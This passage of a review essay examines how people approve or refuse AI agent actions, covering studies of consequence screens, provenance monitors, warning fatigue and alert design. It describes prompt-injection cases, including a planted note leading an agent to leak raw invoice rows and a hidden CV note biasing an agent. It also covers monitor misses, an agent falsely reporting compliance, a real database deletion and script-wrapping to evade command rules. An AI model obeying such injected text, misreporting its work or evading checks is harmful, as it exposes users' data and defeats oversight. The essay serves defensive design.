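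The log already recorded that the agent had selected raw invoice rows, but the approver had to notice that entry and connect it to report.csv. The linked screen showed this connection and added no new facts. Comparing the two screens therefore tests whether the arrangement of the evidence matters, while the earlier steps test whether more evidence helps.

| | Plain prompt | Exact arguments | Event log | Linked consequences |
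| - | - | - | - | - |
| Unsafe approval rate | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

Giving people more information, before any linking, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the drop in unsafe approvals. Some of that information was the user's restriction, which neither of the first two screens displayed. The participants were reviewing scripted jobs, so they had no memory of typing "summary totals only". The log added the restriction and the history together, so we can't tell which did more. This would be useful to know because repeating the user's instruction takes one line of text, while a reliable history is much harder to supply.

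The benefit of the last step, from the log to the linked screen, is much less certain. People approved 39 of 120 bad requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the linked screen. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the linked screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. They describe the analysis as exploratory and did not preregister it. The linked screen may therefore have made no difference to unsafe approvals, though it probably saved a few seconds compared with the log (5.4, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0).

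Linking seemed to help most in the longest workflows, which had 12 steps. In these, people approved 13 of 60 bad requests with the linked screen and 20 of 60 with the log. But when the fault depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each screen. If an agent had copied the raw rows into a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet into a draft and the draft into report.csv, one sentence might not be enough to explain what had happened. These groups of requests are small and overlap, so the pattern is only suggestive.

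### Better judgment or readier refusal

Legitimate approvals fell along with unsafe ones, so some of the improvement could be plain caution. The formulas for sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), applied to the pooled approval rates, give a rough answer:

| | Plain prompt | Exact arguments | Event log | Linked consequences |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| d′ (higher means better discrimination) | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
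| c (lower means readier refusal) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Approvers with more evidence seem to have become both better at telling bad requests from good ones (measured by d′) and more inclined to refuse (measured by c). The shift toward refusing is clearer. Between the plain prompt and the linked screen, c fell by 0.57 (± about 0.27). d′ rose by 0.52 (± about 0.54), so the true change could just about be zero. Both margins of error are too narrow because they treat each person's 12 decisions as independent. Between the log and the linked screen, neither change can be distinguished from chance.

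More caution was appropriate here, since half of the requests were bad. Suppose instead that only 2% were bad and the rates stayed the same. Counting a refused good action as one unit of loss and an allowed bad one as 20, as before, the plain prompt would lose 302 units over 1,000 requests and the linked screen 236. But the linked screen also takes about 17 seconds longer per request. If one unit is five minutes of work, the extra time brings its total to 292, only slightly better than the plain prompt. The log would come to 327, which is worse.

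The comparison looks very different when mistakes are serious. If allowing a bad action were 100 times as harmful as refusing a good one, the total loss, including the extra time, would be 1,182 units with the plain prompt and 678 with the linked screen. These totals hold only if people would approve at the same rates when bad requests are rare, which is doubtful.

### When the monitor behind the screen is wrong

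Every statement on the linked screen was correct in the experiment with people, but in real use a program has to work out the consequences. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to do this and tested it separately.

The monitor relies on recorded tool calls, not on the agent's description of them. Whenever the agent writes a file, the file inherits the origins of everything that went into it, so the origins of report.csv include the raw invoice rows. Before an action with outside effects, the monitor checks what the action would do against the user's restriction and returns "violation", "allowed" or "unknown". The participants never saw these verdicts.

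In the invoice case, inherited origins alone don't show whether a file contains individual rows or only totals, because the agent produces both from the raw rows. The monitor must therefore distinguish copying rows from summing them. The wording on the screen is ambiguous in the same way, since "built from raw invoice rows" could loosely describe either file. "Contains individual invoice rows" would be harder to misread.

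On 120 scripted violations and 120 matching proper actions, the monitor gave these verdicts. The last two columns are calculated from the counts:

| Verdict | Violations | Proper actions | Likelihood ratio | Risk if 2% of actions are bad |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Violation | 107 | 5 | 21 | 30% |
| Unknown | 6 | 2 | 3 | 6% |
| Allowed | 7 | 113 | 0.06 | 0.1% |

A "violation" verdict would be strong counterevidence. An "unknown" verdict would barely justify a refusal at the earlier threshold of 4.8%, and that estimate is based on eight cases.

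The seven missed violations are the dangerous ones, because the screen would give the approver no sign of the fault. Hossain and colleagues did not test how people respond to a missing or mistaken consequence statement, but they say this needs to be studied next. The mammogram experiments suggest that people may search less carefully when an aid has flagged nothing. The monitor also misses more violations when the records have gaps. It flagged 69 of 80 cumulative violations (those visible only in light of earlier steps) with complete records, but only 51 with partial records.

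The researchers also removed parts of the monitor to find out which ones mattered. Without the comparison to the user's restriction, it flagged only 30 of the 80 cumulative violations, and its false alarms on proper actions rose from 5 to 15 in 120. The likelihood ratio for cumulative violations fell from about 21 to 3. A general warning that an action is sensitive is thus a poor replacement for one that applies the user's instruction to the specific file.

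These results make it unclear why a person should decide at all. The monitor flagged 89% of violations and 4% of proper actions, while people with the linked screen refused 76% of bad requests and 14% of good ones. The two tests used different cases, so the comparison is loose. But when the monitor blocked actions without human involvement, forbidden effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

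Automatic blocking was much more disruptive when records were incomplete. Only 76.7% of legitimate runs finished under those conditions, because it also stopped every "unknown" case. Hossain and colleagues suggest blocking clear violations automatically and sending unknown cases to a person, with the missing evidence named. This seems sensible, but their participants never judged such a case, so nobody knows whether people would handle them well.

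### Faster checking without fewer missed errors

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check an agent's work after it has finished. Their agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and displays a long record of its steps. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

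In the first study, people ran tasks with the ordinary display and often missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Many complained that the record was too wordy to review.

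The second study tried three shorter summaries. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a paragraph linking to the evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so these numbers are weak evidence for ranking the summaries. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent had followed a reasonable process, but an agent with a sensible plan can still make mistakes in carrying it out.

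For the third study, the researchers combined the best features into one screen. It marked each requirement of the task with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. It also listed assumptions the agent had made without asking, such as choosing the most common breed of dog. Clicking an item opened the relevant screenshot or step. Each participant judged four answers with this screen and four with the ordinary display, and half the answers were wrong.

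| | Ordinary display | New screen |
| - | - | - |
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Accuracy rose slightly with the new screen, from 72.9% to 77.1%, but people accepted just as many wrong answers as with the ordinary one. The whole gain came from two right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary screen. These counts are calculated from the published averages. People caught errors about 40 seconds sooner with the new screen, although the interval for that effect includes no change.

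The change in confidence may be the most serious result. With the ordinary display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, so their doubts could have prompted another look. With the new screen, that difference disappeared. Misplaced confidence rose by 0.85 standard deviations, but this estimate is imprecise, with 11 cases on each side and an interval of 0.01 to 1.88.

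Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks help explain their result. They wrote the marks by hand from the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the screen showed a tick. For the auditor request, an equivalent screen might show a green tick beside "summary totals only" because the agent reported that it had complied. Hossain and colleagues took their facts from an independent recorder and found the opposite tendency: people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better on the linked screen than on the log. The source of the evidence could explain the difference, but the tasks and layouts also differed, and both effects are uncertain.

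### Warnings to people supervising an agent

Two other experiments come closer to telling people that an agent may be wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that attackers had secretly compromised. In one scenario, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV made the agent recommend that applicant. Each person completed three of nine such tasks under one of three kinds of warning. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

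| Warning | Noticed something |
| - | - |
| One disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A small reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| A pop-up that interrupted suspicious output and required a click | 25.0% |

The pop-up, which interrupted people at suspicious output, worked best, but most people still noticed nothing. It helped more when people could easily check the output. For a cover letter, where the odd text was on the page, the share of people who noticed a problem rose from 6% with the disclaimer to 40% with the pop-up. For an assistant that leaked private information by e-mail, the share rose only from 9% to 15%. This fits the maze experiments, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when people could check them easily.

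Warnings could also reassure people. Among those who missed the attack, people who had seen reminders or pop-ups often reported trusting the agent more afterwards. One participant said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety". An approver who sees an objection on the screen might likewise assume that somebody is already looking after the risks, which would defeat the objection's purpose.

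The experiment has important weaknesses as a guide to approval prompts. Li and colleagues measured what people noticed, not what they allowed. Every scenario contained an attack, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. The paper also reports group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 people in the method section but 183, 60 and 60 in the results, which makes it hard to judge how precise the differences between groups are.

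Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who used a coding agent to write six short programs. The agent's code was sometimes faulty. Some faults made the supplied checks fail, and a comment then identified the problem. With silent faults, the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned everyone at the start that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

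That general warning was not enough. Participants fixed the silent fault in only 28 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily found faults when a failed check pointed to them. This difference seems to support showing specific disconfirming facts over urging general caution, but it is partly a result of the study design, because nobody could finish a task until its checks passed. Approval prompts rarely force the approver to resolve the evidence in this way.

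The same experiment suggests that a visible failure keeps people alert only briefly. When a silent fault came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues found the difference statistically significant, though the second figure comes from only six people. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of silent faults, whether they met them before or after a visible failure. An approver who has just caught the agent sending raw rows may look closely at the next request, but will probably be less alert to problems in later ones.

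In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people watch an agent use websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes or misleading questions. The people could interrupt the agent or take over. In one example without supervision, an agent accepted personalised advertising because it wrongly treated this as necessary to subscribe to a channel. Human supervision helped avoid more of these traps, but it also narrowed people's attention and increased their mental load. More text beside the agent's actions could add to that load unless it shows people where to look.

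### The missing comparison

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an explicit counterargument. Hossain and colleagues stated facts without arguing that the action was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues changed the requirements, assumptions, highlights and links all at once. Li and colleagues compared warnings with other warnings, and Yan used prompts that described each action without recommending for or against it. No published study appears to have compared how often people approve the same unsafe and legitimate agent actions with and without a stated reason to refuse.

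The closest evidence on objections versus facts comes from an AI approver. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each proposed command in an isolated copy of the workspace, with network access off, before allowing it. Caper records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted, then gives a language model a short report. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

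The test used 102 dangerous tasks, each with a safe twin. The twins had the same request and command, but the command started a harmful tool in the dangerous task and a harmless one in the safe task. For instance, a routine clean-up command might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for each of the six existing systems tested. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins.

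The approver also received predictions of what a command would do, instead of its observed effects. Predictions reduced harm but not the blocking of safe commands, while observed effects reduced both. Like a counterargument such as "this could delete your source code", a prediction can sound equally convincing for a harmful command and its safe twin. If people respond in the same way, objections without facts will mainly make them refuse more. However, language models don't get bored with reports, so observed effects could help a person less after many prompts.

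The same paired design would work with people. Half of the auditor requests could attach raw rows and half could attach totals, with everything else the same. Approvers would see the objection alone, an accurate description of the file's contents alone, both, or neither. The objection would be worth adding to the description only if approvers who saw both blocked more of the requests with raw rows than approvers who saw the description alone, without blocking more of the requests with totals.

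## Fitting counterevidence into rapid approval

Most of the experiments described so far gave people more time, fewer decisions, and far more bad cases than a working approver has. These differences matter much more for some methods than for others.

### Tested conditions and working conditions

| Method | Time and repetition | Wrong or bad cases | People and their starting view |
| - | - | - | - |
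| Listing reasons for quiz answers | About 3 minutes each, 10 questions | About a third | Volunteers with no stake in the answer |
| Premortem on the torpedo plan | 45 minutes, once | One plan with real flaws | Experienced staff working in teams |
| AI counterarguments for diagnoses | 30 cases, with the right answer after each | 29% | Doctors who had already chosen a diagnosis |
| Quotations for fact-checking | About 4 minutes each | 40% | People without fact-checking training |
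| Linked consequences for agent actions | 33 seconds each, 12 requests | 50% | Volunteers reviewing scripted jobs |
| Approval prompt in daily use | Seconds each, often dozens a day | Probably a few per cent at most | Usually the user, who wants the job finished |

Asking approvers to come up with objections is the hardest method to adapt to rapid approval. At three minutes each, listing reasons for 100 prompts would take five hours. Having software supply one sentence of counterevidence fits better, because people can read it in a few seconds. But nobody has tested such sentences on people who see them all day and rarely find anything wrong.

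Approvers also get patchier feedback than the doctors who read counterarguments. They may notice a deleted file within the hour, but they seldom find out whether an action they refused would have been fine.

A user waiting for an agent to finish usually wants to say yes, and drug alerts suggest how much a starting view can matter. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and 96% (calculated from the published counts) when the patient had not. Clinicians may have had good grounds for this difference, because a patient who has taken a drug without trouble gives them a real reason to continue. An approver who has safely allowed the same command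 50 times has a similar reason to allow it again, but a poor one if the command now goes to a different server.

### A day's time budget

Hossain and colleagues measured a median of 16.3 seconds per decision with the plain prompt and 33.2 seconds with the linked screen. At 100 prompts a day, that comes to about 27 minutes or 55 minutes. The table below adds the approval rates from their experiment and assumes that two of the 100 requests are bad:

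| Arrangement | Time per day | Bad actions allowed | Proper actions refused |
| - | - | - | - |
| Plain prompt for every request | 27 min | 1.1 | 8 |
| Linked screen for every request | 55 min | 0.5 | 14 |
| Linked screen for five requests, the rest automatic | Under 3 min | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In the bottom row, software picks the five requests and includes 80% of the bad ones. The other 95 run without a prompt.

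Using the linked screen for every action takes 28 minutes longer than using plain prompts and stops about 0.6 more bad actions, which works out to 46 minutes of extra reading per additional bad action stopped. Approvers also refuse about six more proper actions. This tradeoff could be well worth it for a team that handles payments but unreasonable for someone editing a personal website.

Selection saves a lot of time but provides somewhat less protection. It still lets through fewer bad actions than plain prompts on every request, provided the software selects at least 59% of the bad ones. The estimate for selected requests is also more believable than the other two, because about a third of the selected requests would be bad, which is much closer to the half in the experiment than 2% is.

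These times come from people who made only 12 decisions each. Someone who sees 100 prompts a day may not read the extra text, in which case the linked screen would take less time and help less than the table suggests.

### What repetition does to warnings

Wang and colleagues compare approval prompts with browser security warnings, which they say users click through more than 90% of the time. Browser records from 2013 show lower rates. Firefox users clicked through 33% of warnings about a website's security certificate and 7% of warnings about malicious software. Chrome users clicked through 70% and 23%. Chrome's higher rate for certificate warnings may be partly due to repetition, since Firefox could remember an exception while Chrome showed the warning again. Chrome later redesigned its certificate warning, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

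*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on repeated warnings over several weeks. The researchers asked students to install and rank three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed the app's permissions. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as letting the app charge their credit card or delete their photos. The analysis covered 102 students, who saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day.

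At the start, students rejected 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance, for example through different colours, symbols or animations, rejected 76%. Attention partly recovered after a day without warnings. The decline occurred even though students saw fewer than five warnings a day and more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, which regularly reminded them to look. Some students may have learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored the rule, which would be a different problem from fading attention.

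Requiring people to interact with the text before they respond also remains fairly effective. In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated an experiment in which people dismissed a series of pop-up windows by clicking "Yes". Then the text told them to click "No" instead. One group could click straight away, while the other first had to move the cursor across the important text.

| Windows seen before the change | Clicked "No" without the cursor task | Clicked "No" with the cursor task |
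| - | - | - |
| 1 | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 15% | 37% |

The cursor task more than doubled the number of people who noticed the change after 20 windows, but most people still missed it. By then, the task had raised the median response time from 2.0 to 4.7 seconds. On 100 prompts a day, that would add about four and a half minutes, which is little compared with the time the linked screen would add. The task only draws attention to the text, so the text has to contain something worth reading.

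In another experiment, Busse and colleagues gave some participants a small bonus that they would lose if they accepted a message from an unknown sender. The bonus reduced wrong responses by 12 to 14 percentage points. Approvers with their own files at stake may therefore do better than testers in a disposable environment. But responding to the windows was the participants' main task, while an approver is usually trying to do something else.

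*The Fog of Warnings* (2025) found in three experiments that people who learn to ignore ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings that resemble them, even when they have never seen those warnings before. The effect was weaker when the warning looked different or required a different kind of response. A screen for serious requests should therefore look different from the box that asks permission to run tests.

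### Fewer alerts for clinicians

Hospitals have long interrupted busy clinicians with drug alerts. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. Many of these overrides are probably correct. At one medical centre in the review, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and cut the number of alerts by 75%, after which staff accepted them more readily.

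If the redesign kept every significant alert, the share of alerts worth reading would have risen from about one in 12 to one in three. The review doesn't establish that it kept them all. Greater acceptance could also mean that staff were happier with a system that no longer showed alerts for some real dangers.

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a hospital that sorted its prescription alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings stopped 54.2%, and the 52,146 reminders stopped only 517, or 1.0%. The levels covered different kinds of error, and a mandatory alert presumably leaves a doctor little choice, so these differences don't only reflect how much attention doctors paid. Even so, a small grey note in an approval prompt saying "this action may have side effects"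 would probably be about as ineffective as the reminders.

The evidence for particular remedies is weaker than their popularity suggests. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, found that tiered alerts, required reasons for overriding a serious alert, and software that learns which alerts to suppress had each proved feasible only in single-site studies. It also describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than nurses who received fewer than ten. However, the nurses rated their own vigilance, and busy wards may produce both more alerts and more tired nurses.

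### Missing what rarely appears

Even an attentive approver may miss bad actions because they are so rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known visual search experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of them did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, with an average shift in criterion (c) of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity (d′) did not change reliably. Shifts were larger in smaller studies, so the average is probably too high, but the direction is consistent.

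In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people using the linked screen had a d′ of 1.77 and a c of 0.19. If the rarity of bad actions raised c by 0.5 and left d′ unchanged, they would allow 42% of bad actions instead of 24%, and 94% of proper actions instead of 86%.

Part of that shift would be sensible. If 2% of requests are bad and allowing a bad one does 20 times as much harm as refusing a proper one, the best c for these approvers is about 0.5. If it does 100 times as much harm, the best c is about −0.4, so they should become much more willing to refuse, even though the rarity of bad requests pushes them towards approving. Deleting a company's customer records is probably in the second category.

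Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because they were repeatedly told they were right to report nothing. An agent that announces "Done" after each approved action may have a similar effect. Expertise and time limits made no reliable difference in the same analysis, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the problem also affects radiologists and airport screeners, so being good at the job doesn't guarantee protection.

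Slowing people down doesn't seem to stop them from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback helped them find more rare targets, but these also produced more false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame drifting attention, which might explain why extra time alone does so little.

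For approvers, a burst could be several planted bad requests that the software would never carry out, each followed by an explanation of what was wrong. Nobody has tested this with agents. It would take time and make people refuse more legitimate actions, so it makes more sense for someone who guards a payment system than for every user of a coding agent.

### Every action, selected actions or the plan

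If every prompt includes counterevidence, no software has to predict which actions deserve attention. The approver also sees the steps in order and may notice a pattern. But the daily budget, the record of repeated warnings and the simulated reviewer in *Oversight Has a Capacity* are all reasons not to include it every time. Reviewing everything is reasonable for a short job in which almost every step is serious, such as moving money between a few accounts.

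Showing the screen only for selected actions keeps it unusual and raises the share of bad requests among those it covers. Fixed rules or a model can make the selection. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon Web Services, recommends fixed rules because text planted by an attacker could lead a model to rate a dangerous request as low risk. Its baseline lets an agent read data freely, requires one reviewer for minor changes, and sets stricter requirements for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

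Under such rules, the e-mail to the auditor would get a fuller screen because it leaves the company. A rule can't detect that report.csv contains raw rows, but it can ensure that software looks up the file's history and a person sees the result.

A bad action that matches no rule runs without the approver seeing it. For example, the agent might save the raw rows in an internal folder that the auditor can access. No message leaves the company and no prompt appears. A monitor that traces files might catch this, but the one built by Hossain and colleagues missed some violations even with complete records. An approver who sees only five requests a day may also assume the software has properly checked the other 95.

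Companies can estimate how many bad actions they are missing by having someone review a random sample of the actions that ran automatically. The sample has to be large, which takes work. Even if a reviewer checks 300 actions and finds nothing wrong, the true share of bad ones could still be as high as 1%. At 95 automatic actions a day, that would be almost one bad action a day.

Reviewing the plan before work starts avoids most of the time pressure. The approver can spend ten minutes reading it, do a short premortem, and make changes. People also reject plans far more often than commands. But a plan can't include evidence that only turns up during the work. When the agent planned the invoice job, it had not read the attacker's note, and report.csv did not exist. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

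Plan review is still the best time to settle the restrictions that software will apply later. If the agent asks then whether the auditor may see individual invoices, a monitor can later compare the file with the user's answer. Reviewing the plan and selecting which actions to show the user therefore work better together than either does alone. The plan establishes what the user wants, and the later screen appears when an action is serious or conflicts with the plan.

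### A change to a production database

In July 2025, the coding agent Replit deleted a production database, one that a live service depends on. Wang and colleagues attribute the incident to settings that gave the agent write access to production systems during development work. The obvious remedy is to withhold that access, but an approval screen is useful when an agent sometimes needs to write to production.

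Suppose a developer tells an agent to delete old test accounts and adds "test database only". The agent finds a saved login, connects to the production database by mistake, and asks to run a delete command. Zhong and colleagues found that many prompts show a command instead of its effects. In this example, the delete command would look the same on either database.

Two fixed rules could trigger the fuller screen: the server is a production server, and the command changes or deletes data. The software should identify the server from the connection itself, because the agent's description may repeat its mistake. Before showing the screen, it can run a read-only query to count the accounts that the command would delete. The result might look like this:

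| Part of the screen | Content |
| - | - |
| Your instruction | "Delete old test accounts. Test database only." |
| Proposed action | Delete every account with no login since 1 January 2025 |
| Conflicting fact | This is the production database. The command would delete 48,210 accounts. |
| Unknown | There is no record of a backup from the past 24 hours. Deleting these accounts may also delete their orders. |
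| Choices | Refuse; edit the command; try it on a copy; make a backup and ask again; send to the database's owner; allow once |

The server's identity is the decisive fact, so it should be the easiest thing on the screen to find. The number of accounts also helps, because a developer who expected to remove 200 will notice 48,210. A general warning about deletion wouldn't help the developer tell which database the command will affect, since it would be just as true on the test database. The agent's reason for the command can go below the facts or behind a link.

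For each unknown, the developer has an option that could resolve it. Running the command on a copy of the database would show whether orders disappear too, and making a backup would limit the damage if they did. The developer can also send the request to the database's owner, who might already know the answer. With these options, the developer doesn't have to decide immediately between approving a risky command and stopping the job.

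Extra choices can also give people a more acceptable way to dismiss a warning. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure that appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time, most often saying that they would measure the pressure again, review the patient's chart or discuss it with the patient. In another 14.6% of cases, they asked for a reminder at the next visit. These may all have been good decisions, but the alert could record only what the doctors intended to do. An option labeled "Make a backup and ask again" is safer than "I will check the backup" because the software makes the backup and blocks the command until the developer has answered a second time.

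The screen should not offer "always allow". AWS advises making higher-risk operations ineligible for standing permission, or at least requiring people to renew it regularly. It also recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to another reviewer or the software blocks it. For a deletion this large, the software could also require the developer to type the server's name before allowing it. That would be maddening on every prompt, but it is reasonable for something that happens once a month.

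If the developer had asked for a production clean-up, the same screen would show an instruction that names the production database and perhaps a count of 212 accounts, so they could approve the deletion quickly and with good reason. But the check fails if its rules inspect only the text of the agent's commands, because the agent could put the deletion in a script and ask to run "python3 cleanup.py". The check therefore must run at the database, where it can hold the deletion however the agent sends it.
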